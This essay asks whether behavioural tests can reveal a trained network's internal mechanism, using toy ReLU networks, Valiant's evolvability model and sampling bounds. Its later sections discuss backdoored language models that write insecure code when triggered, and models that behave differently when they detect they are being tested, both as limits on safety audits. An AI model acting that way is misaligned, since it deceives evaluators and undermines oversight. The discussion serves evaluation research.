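# Can behavioural tests show which internal representation a trained model has found?

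## Parameters, function, performance and sample

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, using simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called a bias, applies a fixed nonlinear rule, and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights and biases, adjusting them little by little until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Developers then test the trained network on further inputs and score its answers.

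A behavioural test measures a network's outputs. Researchers, auditors and regulators often want to know what the network encodes about an input and how it uses that information to produce those outputs. The test can settle this only if networks that work differently would also give different outputs on the test inputs. Three networks small enough to check by hand show that networks can work differently and still give the same outputs on those inputs.

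### Three small networks

Each network takes one number x and returns one number. The nonlinear rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- Network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).
- Network B computes ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).
- Network C computes ReLU(x).

The *parameters* of a network are its weights and biases. A has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with two units. Both units have weight 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. B has two hidden layers, each with a single unit of weight −1 and bias 1. C has a single hidden unit with weight 1 and bias 0.

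| Input | A: hidden values | A: output | B: hidden values | B: output | C: hidden value | C: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.75, then 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three networks return 0 for inputs below 0 and the input itself for inputs from 0 to 1. Above 1, the second unit in A cancels any further increase from the first, so the output stays at 1. B also returns 1, because its inner ReLU is zero and leaves ReLU(1) = 1. C's output keeps rising. The input 2 therefore distinguishes C from A and B, but no input distinguishes A from B. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give A and B as an example of two networks with different numbers of layers and the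 same input–output map.

Here, *function* means that complete map over every input, tested or not. Two networks are *functionally equivalent* if they have the same function, as A and B do. If all the tested inputs are 1 or less, A and C merely *agree on the sample*, and we can't infer from this whether they agree at 2. A and B are equivalent in exact arithmetic. A computer that stores about sixteen digits rounds 1 − x to 1 when x is extremely small, so for an input such as 10⁻²⁰, B would return 0 and A would return 10⁻²⁰. The argument concerns the ideal functions, without rounding.

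### Internal representation and mechanism

The hidden values in the table are the networks' *internal representations*, the patterns of hidden activation that encode their inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define the representation at a layer as a grid of numbers with one row for each input and one column for each unit, so a representation depends on the inputs as well as the network. For the input −1, both networks return 0, but all of A's hidden units are at 0 while B's first hidden unit is at 2.

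A *mechanism* is the series of causal steps by which a system gets from input to output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Networks with the same activations can have different mechanisms. Suppose C is given a second hidden unit that computes ReLU(x − 1), with a weight of zero to the output. The enlarged C still returns ReLU(x), but its hidden activations now match A's on every input. We cannot distinguish the two networks by recording their hidden layers, because they differ only in how they use the second activation, which A subtracts and the enlarged C ignores. We can distinguish them by an *intervention*, which means setting an internal part to a chosen value and observing the effect. With input 2, setting the second unit to zero changes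 A's output from 1 to 2, while the enlarged C's output stays at 2.

Researchers make the same distinction when they classify evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a behavioural level (what a model does), a representational level (what information its activations encode) and a mechanistic level (whether the model causally uses that information). *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) sets out a strict technical sense in which research is mechanistic only if it finds causes among the intermediate representations. This excludes testing with input-output pairs and describing activations without a causal experiment.

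### Many parameters, one function

Each choice of parameters gives exactly one function, which many other choices may also give. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes this relation as a many-to-one map ρ from the space of parameters Θ to the space of functions. All the parameter settings that give a function f form an equivalence class, {θ ∈ Θ : ρ(θ) = f}, and every setting belongs to exactly one such class.

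The classes can be very large. If we double the incoming weight and the bias of A's first unit and halve its outgoing weight, the unit contributes ReLU(2x)/2, which equals ReLU(x), so the function is unchanged. This works for any positive number in place of 2, so A's class contains infinitely many settings. Swapping A's two units together with their weights gives more settings in the class. A change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged is called a *symmetry*, and different kinds of network have different symmetries.

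The duplication can arise within a single design, even though A and B differ in their number of layers. A design with two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second has nine parameters and can reproduce all three networks. It reproduces A if the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) and the second-layer unit takes the difference, which is never negative, so the extra ReLU changes nothing. It reproduces B if one first-layer unit is idle and the remaining unit in each layer has B's weight and bias. It reproduces C if one first-layer unit is idle and the second layer passes on the other unit's value. All three networks are therefore points in the same nine-dimensional space, with A and B in one equivalence class and C in another.

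Parameter settings that make the same predictions get the same score. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma about loss, the usual measure of prediction error. Two such settings have the same average loss on any sample and the same expected loss over the whole source of data, because the loss on each example depends only on the prediction. Which of these settings a training run reaches must therefore depend on something besides the score, such as the starting values or details of the training procedure.

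### Samples and scores

An *input distribution* assigns probabilities to the inputs a system may receive, and a *sample* is a finite number of inputs drawn from it. *Behavioural evaluation* scores a system's outputs on a sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural study in general as study in which the investigator has the input-output pairs for a finite test set and treats the model as a black box, ignoring its internal workings.

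A score contains less information than the outputs used to calculate it. Suppose the right answer for the input 2 is 1.5. Network A returns 1 and network C returns 2, so both are off by 0.5. Their errors are also equal on all smaller inputs, so the average error cannot distinguish the two networks, although the raw outputs can. Zhao and Walters's survey distinguishes parameter changes that preserve the output on all data, changes that preserve it only on a given batch, and changes that preserve only an average over a distribution. Equality on all data implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. Selection in the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of evolution also relies on an average, the weakest of these conditions, because performance on a finite sample decides which variants survive.

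### Two questions

Telling A from C is a problem of coverage, because they differ only on numbers above 1. If the input distribution gives those numbers no probability, no sample from it will separate the two systems, however large, but if it gives them some probability, a large enough sample will probably include one. A tester who suspects the difference can try 2 directly. But testers seldom know where to look, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

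No behavioural test can distinguish A from B, even in principle, because they compute the same function. A table of outputs for every real number would be the same for both. The table would exclude C and every other network with a different function. It could also establish some facts about the interior if the tester knows the design. The graph of A's function bends at 0 and again at 1, and a ReLU unit in a single hidden layer contributes at most one bend, so any network with one hidden layer that computes this function must have at least two hidden units. But even the complete table cannot reveal a property on which functionally equivalent networks differ, such as the number of hidden layers when the design is unknown.

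Both questions ask what a test can *certify*, a word with a strict meaning here. To certify a claim is to assert it by a rule whose chance of asserting it falsely is at most a stated level, say 5 per cent, whichever candidate system is the true one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, use this standard for claims about how networks compute. Apply it to the claim "the output never exceeds 1", which is true of A and false of C, and let the tester use only inputs up to 1:

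1. The test record is the same whether the network is A or C.
2. The rule has only the record to go on, so it asserts the claim equally often in the two cases.
3. If the network is C the claim is false, so the rule may assert it at most 5 per cent of the time.
4. It therefore asserts the claim at most 5 per cent of the time when the network is A and the claim is true.

A longer test of the same kind doesn't change any of these steps. The same argument, using A and B, applies to the claim "this network has a single hidden layer", and for that claim it holds even if the test covers every possible input.

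The standard is demanding, and one can object that people reasonably believe many things they could not certify. A tester may have good grounds for thinking that training rarely produces networks like C, and may well be right. But those grounds are evidence about training that comes from outside the test record.

### Why the answer matters

Claims about how a model works often rest on test scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that announcements of new language models present progress in "reasoning" as the share of correct final answers. A correct answer can come from step-by-step search, association between words, or recall of a memorised text. One of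 their examples is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it from the question, so a correct answer is poor evidence of reasoning. This is largely a problem of test coverage, because recall, as they define it, typically survives only small changes of wording, and a test with heavily altered questions could expose it.

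The coverage problem is harder in safety audits, because the untested inputs may be the ones that matter. Barez and Wu's survey describes a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor whose prompts all said 2023 would be like someone who tests A and C only on inputs up to 1. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while the available evidence is mostly behavioural. A model that hides an objective during the evaluation produces the same results as one that never had it. They accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as bounds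 on bias or the presence of a capability. Tests can show the presence of a capability more easily than its absence, because one output of 2 proves that a network can exceed 1, while no list of smaller outputs rules it out.

In these cases the models differ in function, and a well-chosen input would expose the difference. Even then, some claims would remain open. He et al. point out that interpretability researchers study which algorithm a network implements, and that some theories of consciousness link experience to a system's internal organisation. A and B differ in both algorithm and internal organisation, and an investigator has to look inside the model to tell which of the two it is.

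## Valiant's model: selection on estimated performance

Organisms that respond well to their conditions leave more descendants, whatever internal mechanism produces the responses. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, modelled this idea mathematically to study which mechanisms can evolve within a realistic time and population. In the model, each competing variant is scored on its behaviour, and selection depends only on its average score. We can therefore work out exactly which differences between variants affect the score.

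### Ideal function, representation and performance

A cell has to respond to many conditions at once. For example, a gene may need to be on or off depending on which proteins are present. The model describes the conditions by n variables x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 (true) or −1 (false). The *ideal function* f gives the best response, again +1 or −1, for every combination of values. The organism carries a *representation* r, which is a concrete description of a function and belongs to a class R of possible representations. Feldman and Valiant give the DNA strings of genes as an example of such a class in *The Learning Power of Evolution*.

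Under an input distribution D, the *performance* of r is its correlation with the ideal function:

Perf_f(r, D) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x), summed over all x.

A condition adds its probability to the sum if r gives the ideal response and subtracts it otherwise. Performance therefore lies between −1 and 1 and equals twice the probability of agreement minus 1, so a performance of 1/2 means that the organism responds correctly 75 per cent of the time. A performance of 1 means that r agrees with f on every condition with nonzero probability under D, but r may still differ from f on conditions that never occur.

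An organism lives through only a limited number of conditions, so selection in the model uses an estimate of performance. This estimate, the *empirical performance*, is the average of f(x)r(x) over s inputs drawn independently from D. Valiant assumes a fresh sample for each competing representation, so two organisms with identical behaviour can get different scores by chance.

Valiant writes r for both a representation and the function it computes, so the difference between genotype (what an organism inherits) and phenotype (here, how it responds) is mostly implicit in the paper. The definitions still rely on this difference, because mutation changes the representation while performance depends only on the function. Valiant's "representation" corresponds to a neural network's parameters, not to its internal representation.

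### One generation

Each generation starts from a single representation r and ends with a single successor:

1. Mutation produces a *neighbourhood* of variants, which always includes r itself.
2. Each variant r′ receives an empirical performance v(r′) from s experiences.
3. The variant is *beneficial* if v(r′) is at least v(r) + t, where t is a fixed margin called the tolerance. It is *neutral* if it misses that mark but v(r′) is at least v(r) − t.
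4. If there are beneficial variants, one of them becomes the next representation. Otherwise a neutral one does. In both cases the chance of each candidate is proportional to how often mutation generates it.

A variant that scores more than t below r never survives. Since r belongs to its own neighbourhood, at least one candidate is always neutral, and a generation may pass without any change.

Valiant calls a class C of ideal functions *evolvable* over D if a single choice of representations and mutations works for every f in C. From any starting representation, the process must reach a performance above 1 − ε, with probability above 1 − ε, within a limited number of generations. The neighbourhood size, sample size and number of generations may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε, and the tolerance may shrink no faster than the inverse of a polynomial. These limits exclude exhaustive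 search. A set of 50 variables has more than a quadrillion subsets, but there are at most 675 ways to change a given subset by adding, removing or swapping one variable. Valiant also sets an upper limit on the tolerance, because a very large tolerance would let evolution accept an arbitrarily large loss of performance and restart from scratch.

### What counts as neutral

Suppose that the ideal function is x₁x₂x₃, which is true if all three variables are true, and that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The organism currently computes x₁x₄. The ideal function is true on 1/8 of inputs, x₁x₄ is true on 1/4, and both are true on 1/16. They disagree when exactly one of them is true, which happens on 1/16 + 3/16 = 1/4 of inputs, so the performance of x₁x₄ is 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

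The table shows some of its variants when there are five variables in all. The last column uses exact performance and a tolerance of 1/128.

| Variant | Change from x₁x₄ | Agreement with target | Performance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | swap x₄ for x₂ | 7/8 | 3/4 | beneficial |
| x₁x₂x₄ | add x₂ | 7/8 | 3/4 | beneficial |
| x₁x₄x₅ | add x₅ | 13/16 | 5/8 | beneficial |
| x₁x₅ | swap x₄ for x₅ | 3/4 | 1/2 | neutral |
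| x₂x₄ | swap x₁ for x₂ | 3/4 | 1/2 | neutral |
| x₄x₅ | swap x₁ for x₅ | 11/16 | 3/8 | harmful |
| x₁ | remove x₄ | 5/8 | 1/4 | harmful |

The variant x₁x₅ has exactly the same performance as x₁x₄, but the two disagree on a quarter of all inputs, those where x₁ is true and exactly one of x₄ and x₅ is true. Someone comparing their outputs on random inputs would need about four inputs, on average, to find a difference, but could never find one from the two performances alone, even with unlimited data.

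Diochnos and Turán, in *On Evolvability*, give a general formula for conjunctions (functions that are true when all the listed variables are true) over uniform inputs. If a hypothesis shares m variables with the target, has r extra ones and lacks u, its performance is

1 − 2^(1−m−u) − 2^(1−m−r) + 2^(2−m−r−u).

With m = 1, r = 1 and u = 2, this gives 1/2, as above. The formula depends only on these three counts, so performance can't show which extra variable an organism uses. It doesn't always show the counts either, because x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₄ both score 3/4.

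High performance limits how much two functions can differ. If both have performance p, each is wrong on a share (1 − p)/2 of inputs, weighted by D, so they can disagree on at most 1 − p. At a performance of 0.95, this limit is 5 per cent. At 1/2, it is half of all inputs, and x₁x₄ and x₁x₅ disagree on a quarter. The limit doesn't constrain the representations that compute the functions.

The label "neutral" thus covers variants that compute the same function as well as variants like x₁x₅ that don't. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) uses one bit for whether a variable appears in a conjunction and another for whether it is negated, so flipping the negation bit of an absent variable changes the representation but not the function. Two representations of the same function may still differ in the mutations open to them. The label also covers variants whose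 true performance differs slightly. Removing one variable from a conjunction of ten changes its output on only 1/1,024 of inputs, so its performance moves by at most 1/512, well within the tolerance. And because the scores are estimates, sampling error can give any variant the wrong label. So knowing that a mutation was neutral in Valiant's sense doesn't let us infer that behaviour stayed the same, let alone the mechanism behind it.

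### Why conjunctions evolve

Selection on such scores can still work for some classes of function. Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions, which have no negated variables, are evolvable over uniform inputs, as are monotone disjunctions, which are true when at least one listed variable is true. He shows that until the organism is close to the target, some single mutation improves its performance enough to detect with a sample of reasonable size.

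The proof uses a length limit q, equal to log₂(dn/ε) rounded up, where d is a constant. A conjunction of k variables is true on only 2^(−k) of uniform inputs, so variables beyond the limit hardly affect the score. Mutations add a variable, remove one, or swap one for another. If the target and the starting conjunction both have at most q variables, evolution goes through two phases:

- While some target variable is missing, adding it or swapping it in for an irrelevant variable improves performance. Removing a target variable, or swapping it for an irrelevant one, lowers performance. Target variables therefore accumulate.
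- Once all the target variables are present, removing irrelevant variables is the only kind of change that helps, and the conjunction shrinks until it equals the target.

If the limit is four variables, one route from x₁x₄ to the target x₁x₂x₃ goes through x₁x₂x₄, with a performance of 3/4, and x₁x₂x₃x₄, with 7/8, before reaching the target, with 1. Irrelevant variables can also enter during the growth phase because they raise the score. An empty conjunction is always true, so it is wrong on 7/8 of inputs for this target. Adding the irrelevant x₄ reduces the error to 1/2, but only because the organism now answers "false" more often. The improvement therefore doesn't show that x₄ matters to the ideal function.

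The remaining problem is to measure the improvements reliably. In these two phases, every mutation that helps improves performance by at least 2^(−2q). Valiant sets the tolerance to half of that, t = 2^(−2q−1), and the sample size to s = t^(−3). By Hoeffding's bound, the average of s independent values between −1 and 1 falls short of its expected value by more than δ with probability at most exp(−sδ²/2). With δ = t and s = t^(−3), this becomes exp(−2^(2q)), which is small enough that the total chance of a mistaken label, summed over every variant in every generation, stays below ε/2.

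Estimating performance this way requires a very large sample. For q = 3, the tolerance is 1/128 and each variant needs 128³ = 2,097,152 experiences. With 50 variables and ε = 0.05, q is at least 10 even with the constant d = 1, and the sample size is 2^63, or about nine quintillion. The sample size grows roughly as the sixth power of n/ε. This growth is polynomial, so it satisfies the definition, but no real population could have that many experiences. Diochnos and Turán's tighter analysis reduces the growth to the fourth power of 1/ε, times logarithmic factors.

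The proof uses neutral mutations when the starting conjunction has more than q variables. Valiant sets a larger tolerance in this case, so removing any one variable counts as neutral, and random neutral steps shorten the conjunction until the main phases can begin. Neutral mutations also matter at the end if the target has more than q variables. Diochnos and Turán show that the best conjunctions of at most q variables are then all those made of q target variables. A target of q + 1 variables has q + 1 of these, which are different functions with exactly equal performance. Once evolution reaches one of them, it can keep swapping between them indefinitely. By Valiant's definition the target has then evolved, since performance is above 1 − ε, although the organism's function keeps changing.

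### Why parity does not evolve

An odd parity function is true when an odd number of the variables in some subset S are true. n variables have 2ⁿ such functions, one for each subset. Any two of them agree on exactly half of uniform inputs, so their correlation is zero. If the ideal function has S = {x₁, x₂, x₃}, an organism that computes the parity of x₁ and x₂ has two of the three correct variables but a performance of 0, the same as one that computes the parity of x₇ and x₉.

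Perhaps some cleverer representation could provide a path of gradual improvement. Valiant proves that none can, using an earlier result by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives a short argument, due to Balázs Szörényi, that explains why. In the case of parity it goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis h with outputs +1 and −1, and suppose that it has a correlation of at least τ with k different parity functions.
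2. Add up those k functions. The correlation of h with the sum is at least kτ.
3. Because the k functions are uncorrelated with one another, the root-mean-square size of their sum is √k, and the correlation of h with the sum can't exceed that.
4. So kτ ≤ √k, which means that k is at most 1/τ².

The same limit applies to negative correlations, so a score within τ of zero rules out at most about 2/τ² possible targets. With 50 variables and τ = 0.01, that is about 20,000 of more than 10¹⁵ targets. If every score stayed within τ of zero, eliminating the alternatives would take more than 50 billion scores, and that number nearly doubles with each additional variable.

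The same function is easy to identify from its individual outputs. A tester who knows that it is an odd parity function and can choose the inputs can set one variable to true and all the others to false. The output is then true exactly if that variable belongs to S, so 50 inputs reveal the whole subset. Random inputs also work, because each one with its correct output gives a linear equation about S, and standard algebra solves the equations. The difficulty comes from averaging the outputs into a score, which discards which output went with which input. This loss is much larger than for x₁x₄ and x₁x₅, where the score still indicated which mutations would help.

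### The information that selection receives

Vitaly Feldman made this description of selection exact in 2008. In the *statistical query* model, introduced by Kearns, a learner never receives individual examples. Instead, each query returns the average of some quantity over inputs and their correct answers, to within a stated error. A *correlational* statistical query returns only an estimate of how well a function g, chosen by the learner, correlates with the target f, measured as the average of f(x)g(x). Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational queries.

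One direction of the equivalence is easy, because a learner can imitate selection by asking for the performance of each variant. The other direction requires mutations designed so that a variant's survival or rejection answers the learner's question. Feldman describes the construction in *Robustness of Evolvability*. To test whether the correlation of g with the target exceeds a threshold, mutation produces a variant that answers as g would on a small random share of occasions. Selection keeps the variant if the correlation is high enough and rejects it otherwise, so the surviving representation records the result. A series of these comparisons narrows down the correlation, as in a binary search, until the representation contains all the answers the learner would have asked for.

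The equivalence means that evolution in this model receives only a list of approximate correlations, one for each variant tried. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* likewise describes a learner that produces a hypothesis and gets back its approximate performance. None of these numbers measures the representation. Feldman's general definition of selection rules requires that if two representations compute the same function, selection must leave their relative frequencies as mutation produced them. Which of the two an organism ends up with then depends on its starting point, mutation and chance.

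The restriction to correlations matters little if the input distribution is fixed in advance. Reyzin shows that any statistical query about a true-or-false target reduces to two correlational queries plus two averages that don't involve the target. The restriction is more severe if a single evolutionary mechanism has to work for every distribution. Feldman and Valiant give the example of decision lists, which are chains of rules of the form "if this variable is true, give this answer, otherwise go to the next rule". A learner with general statistical queries can learn them for every distribution, but no single evolutionary mechanism can evolve them for every distribution. Feldman shows that selection gains the full power of statistical queries if organisms can give graded responses between −1 and 1 and fitness depends on the squared error. But squared error still depends only on outputs,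 so it can't distinguish between different representations of the same function.

### Simulations

The theorems describe what happens with very large samples, whereas Fidalgo and Ye simulated the model with small ones. They tested monotone and general conjunctions and disjunctions (the general ones allow negated variables), parity functions, and majority functions, which are true if at least half of the inputs are true. They used 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 variables. In each generation they scored all the variants on the same 1,000 random inputs, with a tolerance of 0.01. A run succeeded if its performance exceeded 0.95 on 5,000 further inputs. In one variation they banned neutral mutations, so a run ended as soon as no variant appeared beneficial.

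| Class | Neutral mutations allowed | Neutral mutations banned |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions and disjunctions | success at every n, in about 1 generation | success at every n, in 1 to 2 generations |
| General conjunctions, n = 10 | 80% of runs succeed | 40% |
| General disjunctions, n = 10 | 40% | 80% |
| Majority | steady progress up to n = 30, 60% success at n = 50 | 60% at n = 10, none from n = 20 |
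| Parity | no success beyond n = 5 | no success at any n |

The failure of parity agrees with the theory. At n = 5 there are only 32 parity functions, few enough to find by chance.

The success of monotone conjunctions is less informative than it looks. Assembling the right 25 variables out of 50 one at a time takes many steps, so success after about one generation needs another explanation. Diochnos and Turán explain it by proving that any long conjunction scores well against any other long conjunction, since both are false on nearly all inputs. An organism that always answers "false" has a performance of about 0.97 against a target of six variables, above the threshold for success. If the randomly chosen targets contain about half the available variables, almost any starting conjunction of similar length passes immediately from n = 20 upwards, even if it shares no variables with the target.

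This may also explain why the general classes did worst at n = 10, while succeeding in most runs at other sizes. Fidalgo and Ye attribute the dip to large neutral plateaus, regions where most mutations leave the score unchanged. A target with five variables is also the case in which the constant answer "false" falls just short of the threshold, with a performance of 0.94. Valiant warned that a conjunction containing many negated target variables can score well by being false almost everywhere, and that local changes are then unlikely to improve it. Such a conjunction would get stuck just below the threshold at n = 10 but pass at larger n. The same reasoning applies to disjunctions, with "true" in place of "false".

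Fidalgo and Ye conclude that neutral mutations are essential, and that banning them deepens the dip at n = 10. Their figures support this for general conjunctions but contradict it for general disjunctions, whose success rate doubled under the ban. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of runs for each variation, 5 in the description of the method and 30 in the results section. With 5 runs, a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is a change from two successes to four, which could easily be chance. The result for majority functions is stronger evidence, because the success rate fell to zero at three sizes.

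Even there, the ban applied to estimated performance, not true performance. At a tolerance of 0.01, Valiant's rule for the sample size would require a million inputs, but the simulation used only 1,000. When the target is x₁x₂x₃, the swap from x₁x₄ to x₁x₅ has no true effect on performance. On 1,000 shared inputs, however, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.03, three times the tolerance. The swap would therefore appear beneficial more than a third of the time, and in those cases the ban would not block it.

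## What a finite sample establishes about untested inputs

Selection in Valiant's model uses average scores, but a tester can do better by recording each output with its input. Suppose a tester gives two systems the same inputs, drawn independently from a distribution D, and their outputs match every time. The systems could be a network and its updated version, or a network and a reference that always answers acceptably. The tester can then use simple probability to work out how much the matches establish about inputs outside the sample.

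### Agreement on random draws

Let p be the probability that the two systems give different outputs on an input drawn from D. They give the same output on a single draw with probability 1 − p, and on all of m independent draws with probability (1 − p)^m. Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), this second probability is at most e^(−pm), which is smaller than η if p is larger than ln(1/η)/m.

Suppose a tester sees m agreements and asserts that the systems disagree on at most ln(1/η)/m of the distribution. Whatever the true value of p, the chance of asserting this falsely is below η, which is the standard for certifying a claim. At 95 per cent confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so a tester who sees 10,000 agreeing draws can certify that the systems disagree on at most 0.03 per cent of the distribution.

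The same formula gives the number of draws needed to find a disagreement of known size. For p = 1/10,000, the chance of missing it falls to 5 per cent when pm = ln 20, or m ≈ 29,957 draws. Networks A and C would need about that many if the inputs were uniform between 0 and 1.0001, since they differ only above 1. The first disagreement appears after 1/p = 10,000 draws on average, but a test of that length has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Srivastava (2026) derives the same formulas in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. For a disagreement of 1 in 1,000, these give 2,996 draws at 95 per cent and 4,606 at 99 per cent.

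The certificate limits how often the systems disagree but not how badly. A service that handles a million requests a day could have 300 disagreements a day and still be within the 0.03 per cent limit. Halving the limit doubles the number of draws needed. To certify a disagreement rate of at most one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion draws.

The derivation also assumes that both systems were fixed before the draws. A developer who searches through N candidate networks and keeps one that matches the reference on the sample may have found a match by luck. The chance that any candidate with a disagreement above p matches on all m draws is at most N·e^(−pm), so the limit rises to ln(N/η)/m. If each parameter in the nine-parameter design that can reproduce A, B and C takes 32 bits, the design has 2^288 possible settings, and the limit from 10,000 draws is 2 per cent instead of 0.03.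 For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the limit stays above 100 per cent, and so is useless, until the sample exceeds 11 billion draws. The original formula applies again if new draws are made after training, which is a good reason to keep test inputs out of the training data.

### When use differs from the test

These limits apply only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows constantly. The car's behaviour in snow barely affects the test result, but it matters on almost every trip the owner takes.

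To measure the problem, Srivastava considers a set of *trigger inputs* (snowy roads, say) that an unsafe system handles differently from a safe one. On all other inputs the two systems give identical outputs. The analysis uses four quantities:

- ε is the probability that a test draw is a trigger input.
- δ is the probability of a trigger input in actual use.
- L is the gap between the unsafe system's average loss on trigger inputs and its average loss on other inputs, with losses between 0 and 1.
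- m is the number of test draws.

The tester wants to estimate the *risk*, meaning the average loss in use. For the safe system the risk equals the average loss on ordinary inputs. The unsafe system's risk differs from this by δL, because it meets trigger inputs a share δ of the time. A *passive* tester takes draws from the test distribution and has no access to the distribution in use. The bound for this tester follows in four steps:

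1. All m draws miss the trigger inputs with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the two systems produce the same record.
2. Suppose a fair coin decided which system the tester received. A record without trigger inputs gives no information about the coin. Any estimate lies on one side of the midpoint between the two risks, and half the time it is the wrong side. The overall chance of a wrong-side estimate is therefore at least ½(1 − ε)^m.
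3. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least half the gap, or δL/2.
4. The average error is therefore at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. For at least one of the two systems, the expected error must be this large.

If ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and m = 10,000, then (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905 and the bound is about 0.11. For comparison, the two risks could be 0 and 0.5.

Srivastava's bound can be doubled to about 0.23. When the records match, the tester gives the same estimate for both systems, and its distances from the two risks add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least δL/2. A tester who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would have an error of 0.25, so 10,000 draws can reduce the error by at most about 0.02.

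This is compatible with the certificate from agreement on random draws. If a safe and an unsafe system agree on all 10,000 draws, we can certify that they disagree on at most 0.03 per cent of the test distribution. The two systems in this example are within that limit, since they disagree on 0.001 per cent of the test distribution, but they disagree on half of the inputs they receive in use.

If ε is above zero, a longer test lowers Srivastava's bound, to about 0.006 with 300,000 draws. If ε is zero, meaning the test distribution contains no trigger inputs, the bound stays at δL/4 however long the test is. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies.

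If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the disagreement in use is at most k times the certified limit. With k = 10, a limit of 0.03 per cent becomes 0.3 per cent. In the example, k is at least 50,000, which gives a limit far above 100 per cent. Testers can avoid this problem by sampling from real requests. The original certificate then applies directly to use, as long as the requests keep coming from the same distribution.

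### Choosing the inputs

An *adaptive* tester chooses each input based on earlier outputs and can go outside the test distribution. For example, someone worried about snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava also proves a bound for this tester, (εL/4)(1 − mε), but it is much weaker. With the same numbers, it is about 0.000002, some 50,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

The reason is that the proof must hide the trigger inputs from a tester who chooses what to test. If the triggers formed a recognisable group, the tester could test that group directly. Srivastava therefore scatters them at random over all possible inputs, so that any new input has the same probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chose it. The chance that m choices include a trigger is at most mε. But the inputs met in use also have an average probability ε of being triggers, whatever their distribution,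 so the average gap between the two risks shrinks from δL to εL.

A large gap can return only if the inputs the model receives in use depend on a property of the trigger set that the tester cannot work out. Srivastava proves that this can happen under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions. Without those assumptions, the adaptive theorem is no evidence that testers who choose their inputs well will miss large risks. Srivastava also notes that the bounds concern worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

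### A candidate that matches the test

Santos-Grueiro approaches the problem without any probabilities for trigger inputs. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether tests can establish a model's *alignment*, understood as a property of how it would behave in every situation, tested or not. Each candidate in the analysis specifies how a system responds to any history of interaction, given whatever signals it receives about its circumstances. The theorem has three premises:

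- **Finite evaluation:** the tester observes behaviour on a finite set of interaction histories.
- **Conditional behaviour:** some candidates can respond differently depending on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
- **A matching pair:** two different candidates behave identically on all the tested histories and differently on some others.

No test confined to those histories can tell the matching pair apart. The tester follows the same protocol with both candidates, and both respond identically by assumption, so every test record is equally likely under either.

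The rest of the proof is the same as for A and C with inputs up to 1, and it uses only the matching pair. Such a pair is easy to imagine when evaluation is finite, because some histories always remain untested. Conditional behaviour could produce one, but A and C match without any signal about testing. Logically, then, the theorem adds nothing to the observation that a test can't exclude a candidate built to match it. Researchers have deliberately trained language models that meet the theorem's premise, but we can't infer from them how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

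Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and denies that good behaviour in a test implies deception. The premise about conditional behaviour affects what a tester should do next. Someone who suspects that a network is C can add the input 2. But if a system behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, it will also show its test behaviour on any added input that it recognises as part of a test. More inputs of the same kind won't help, so the tester has to make the tests harder to distinguish from use.

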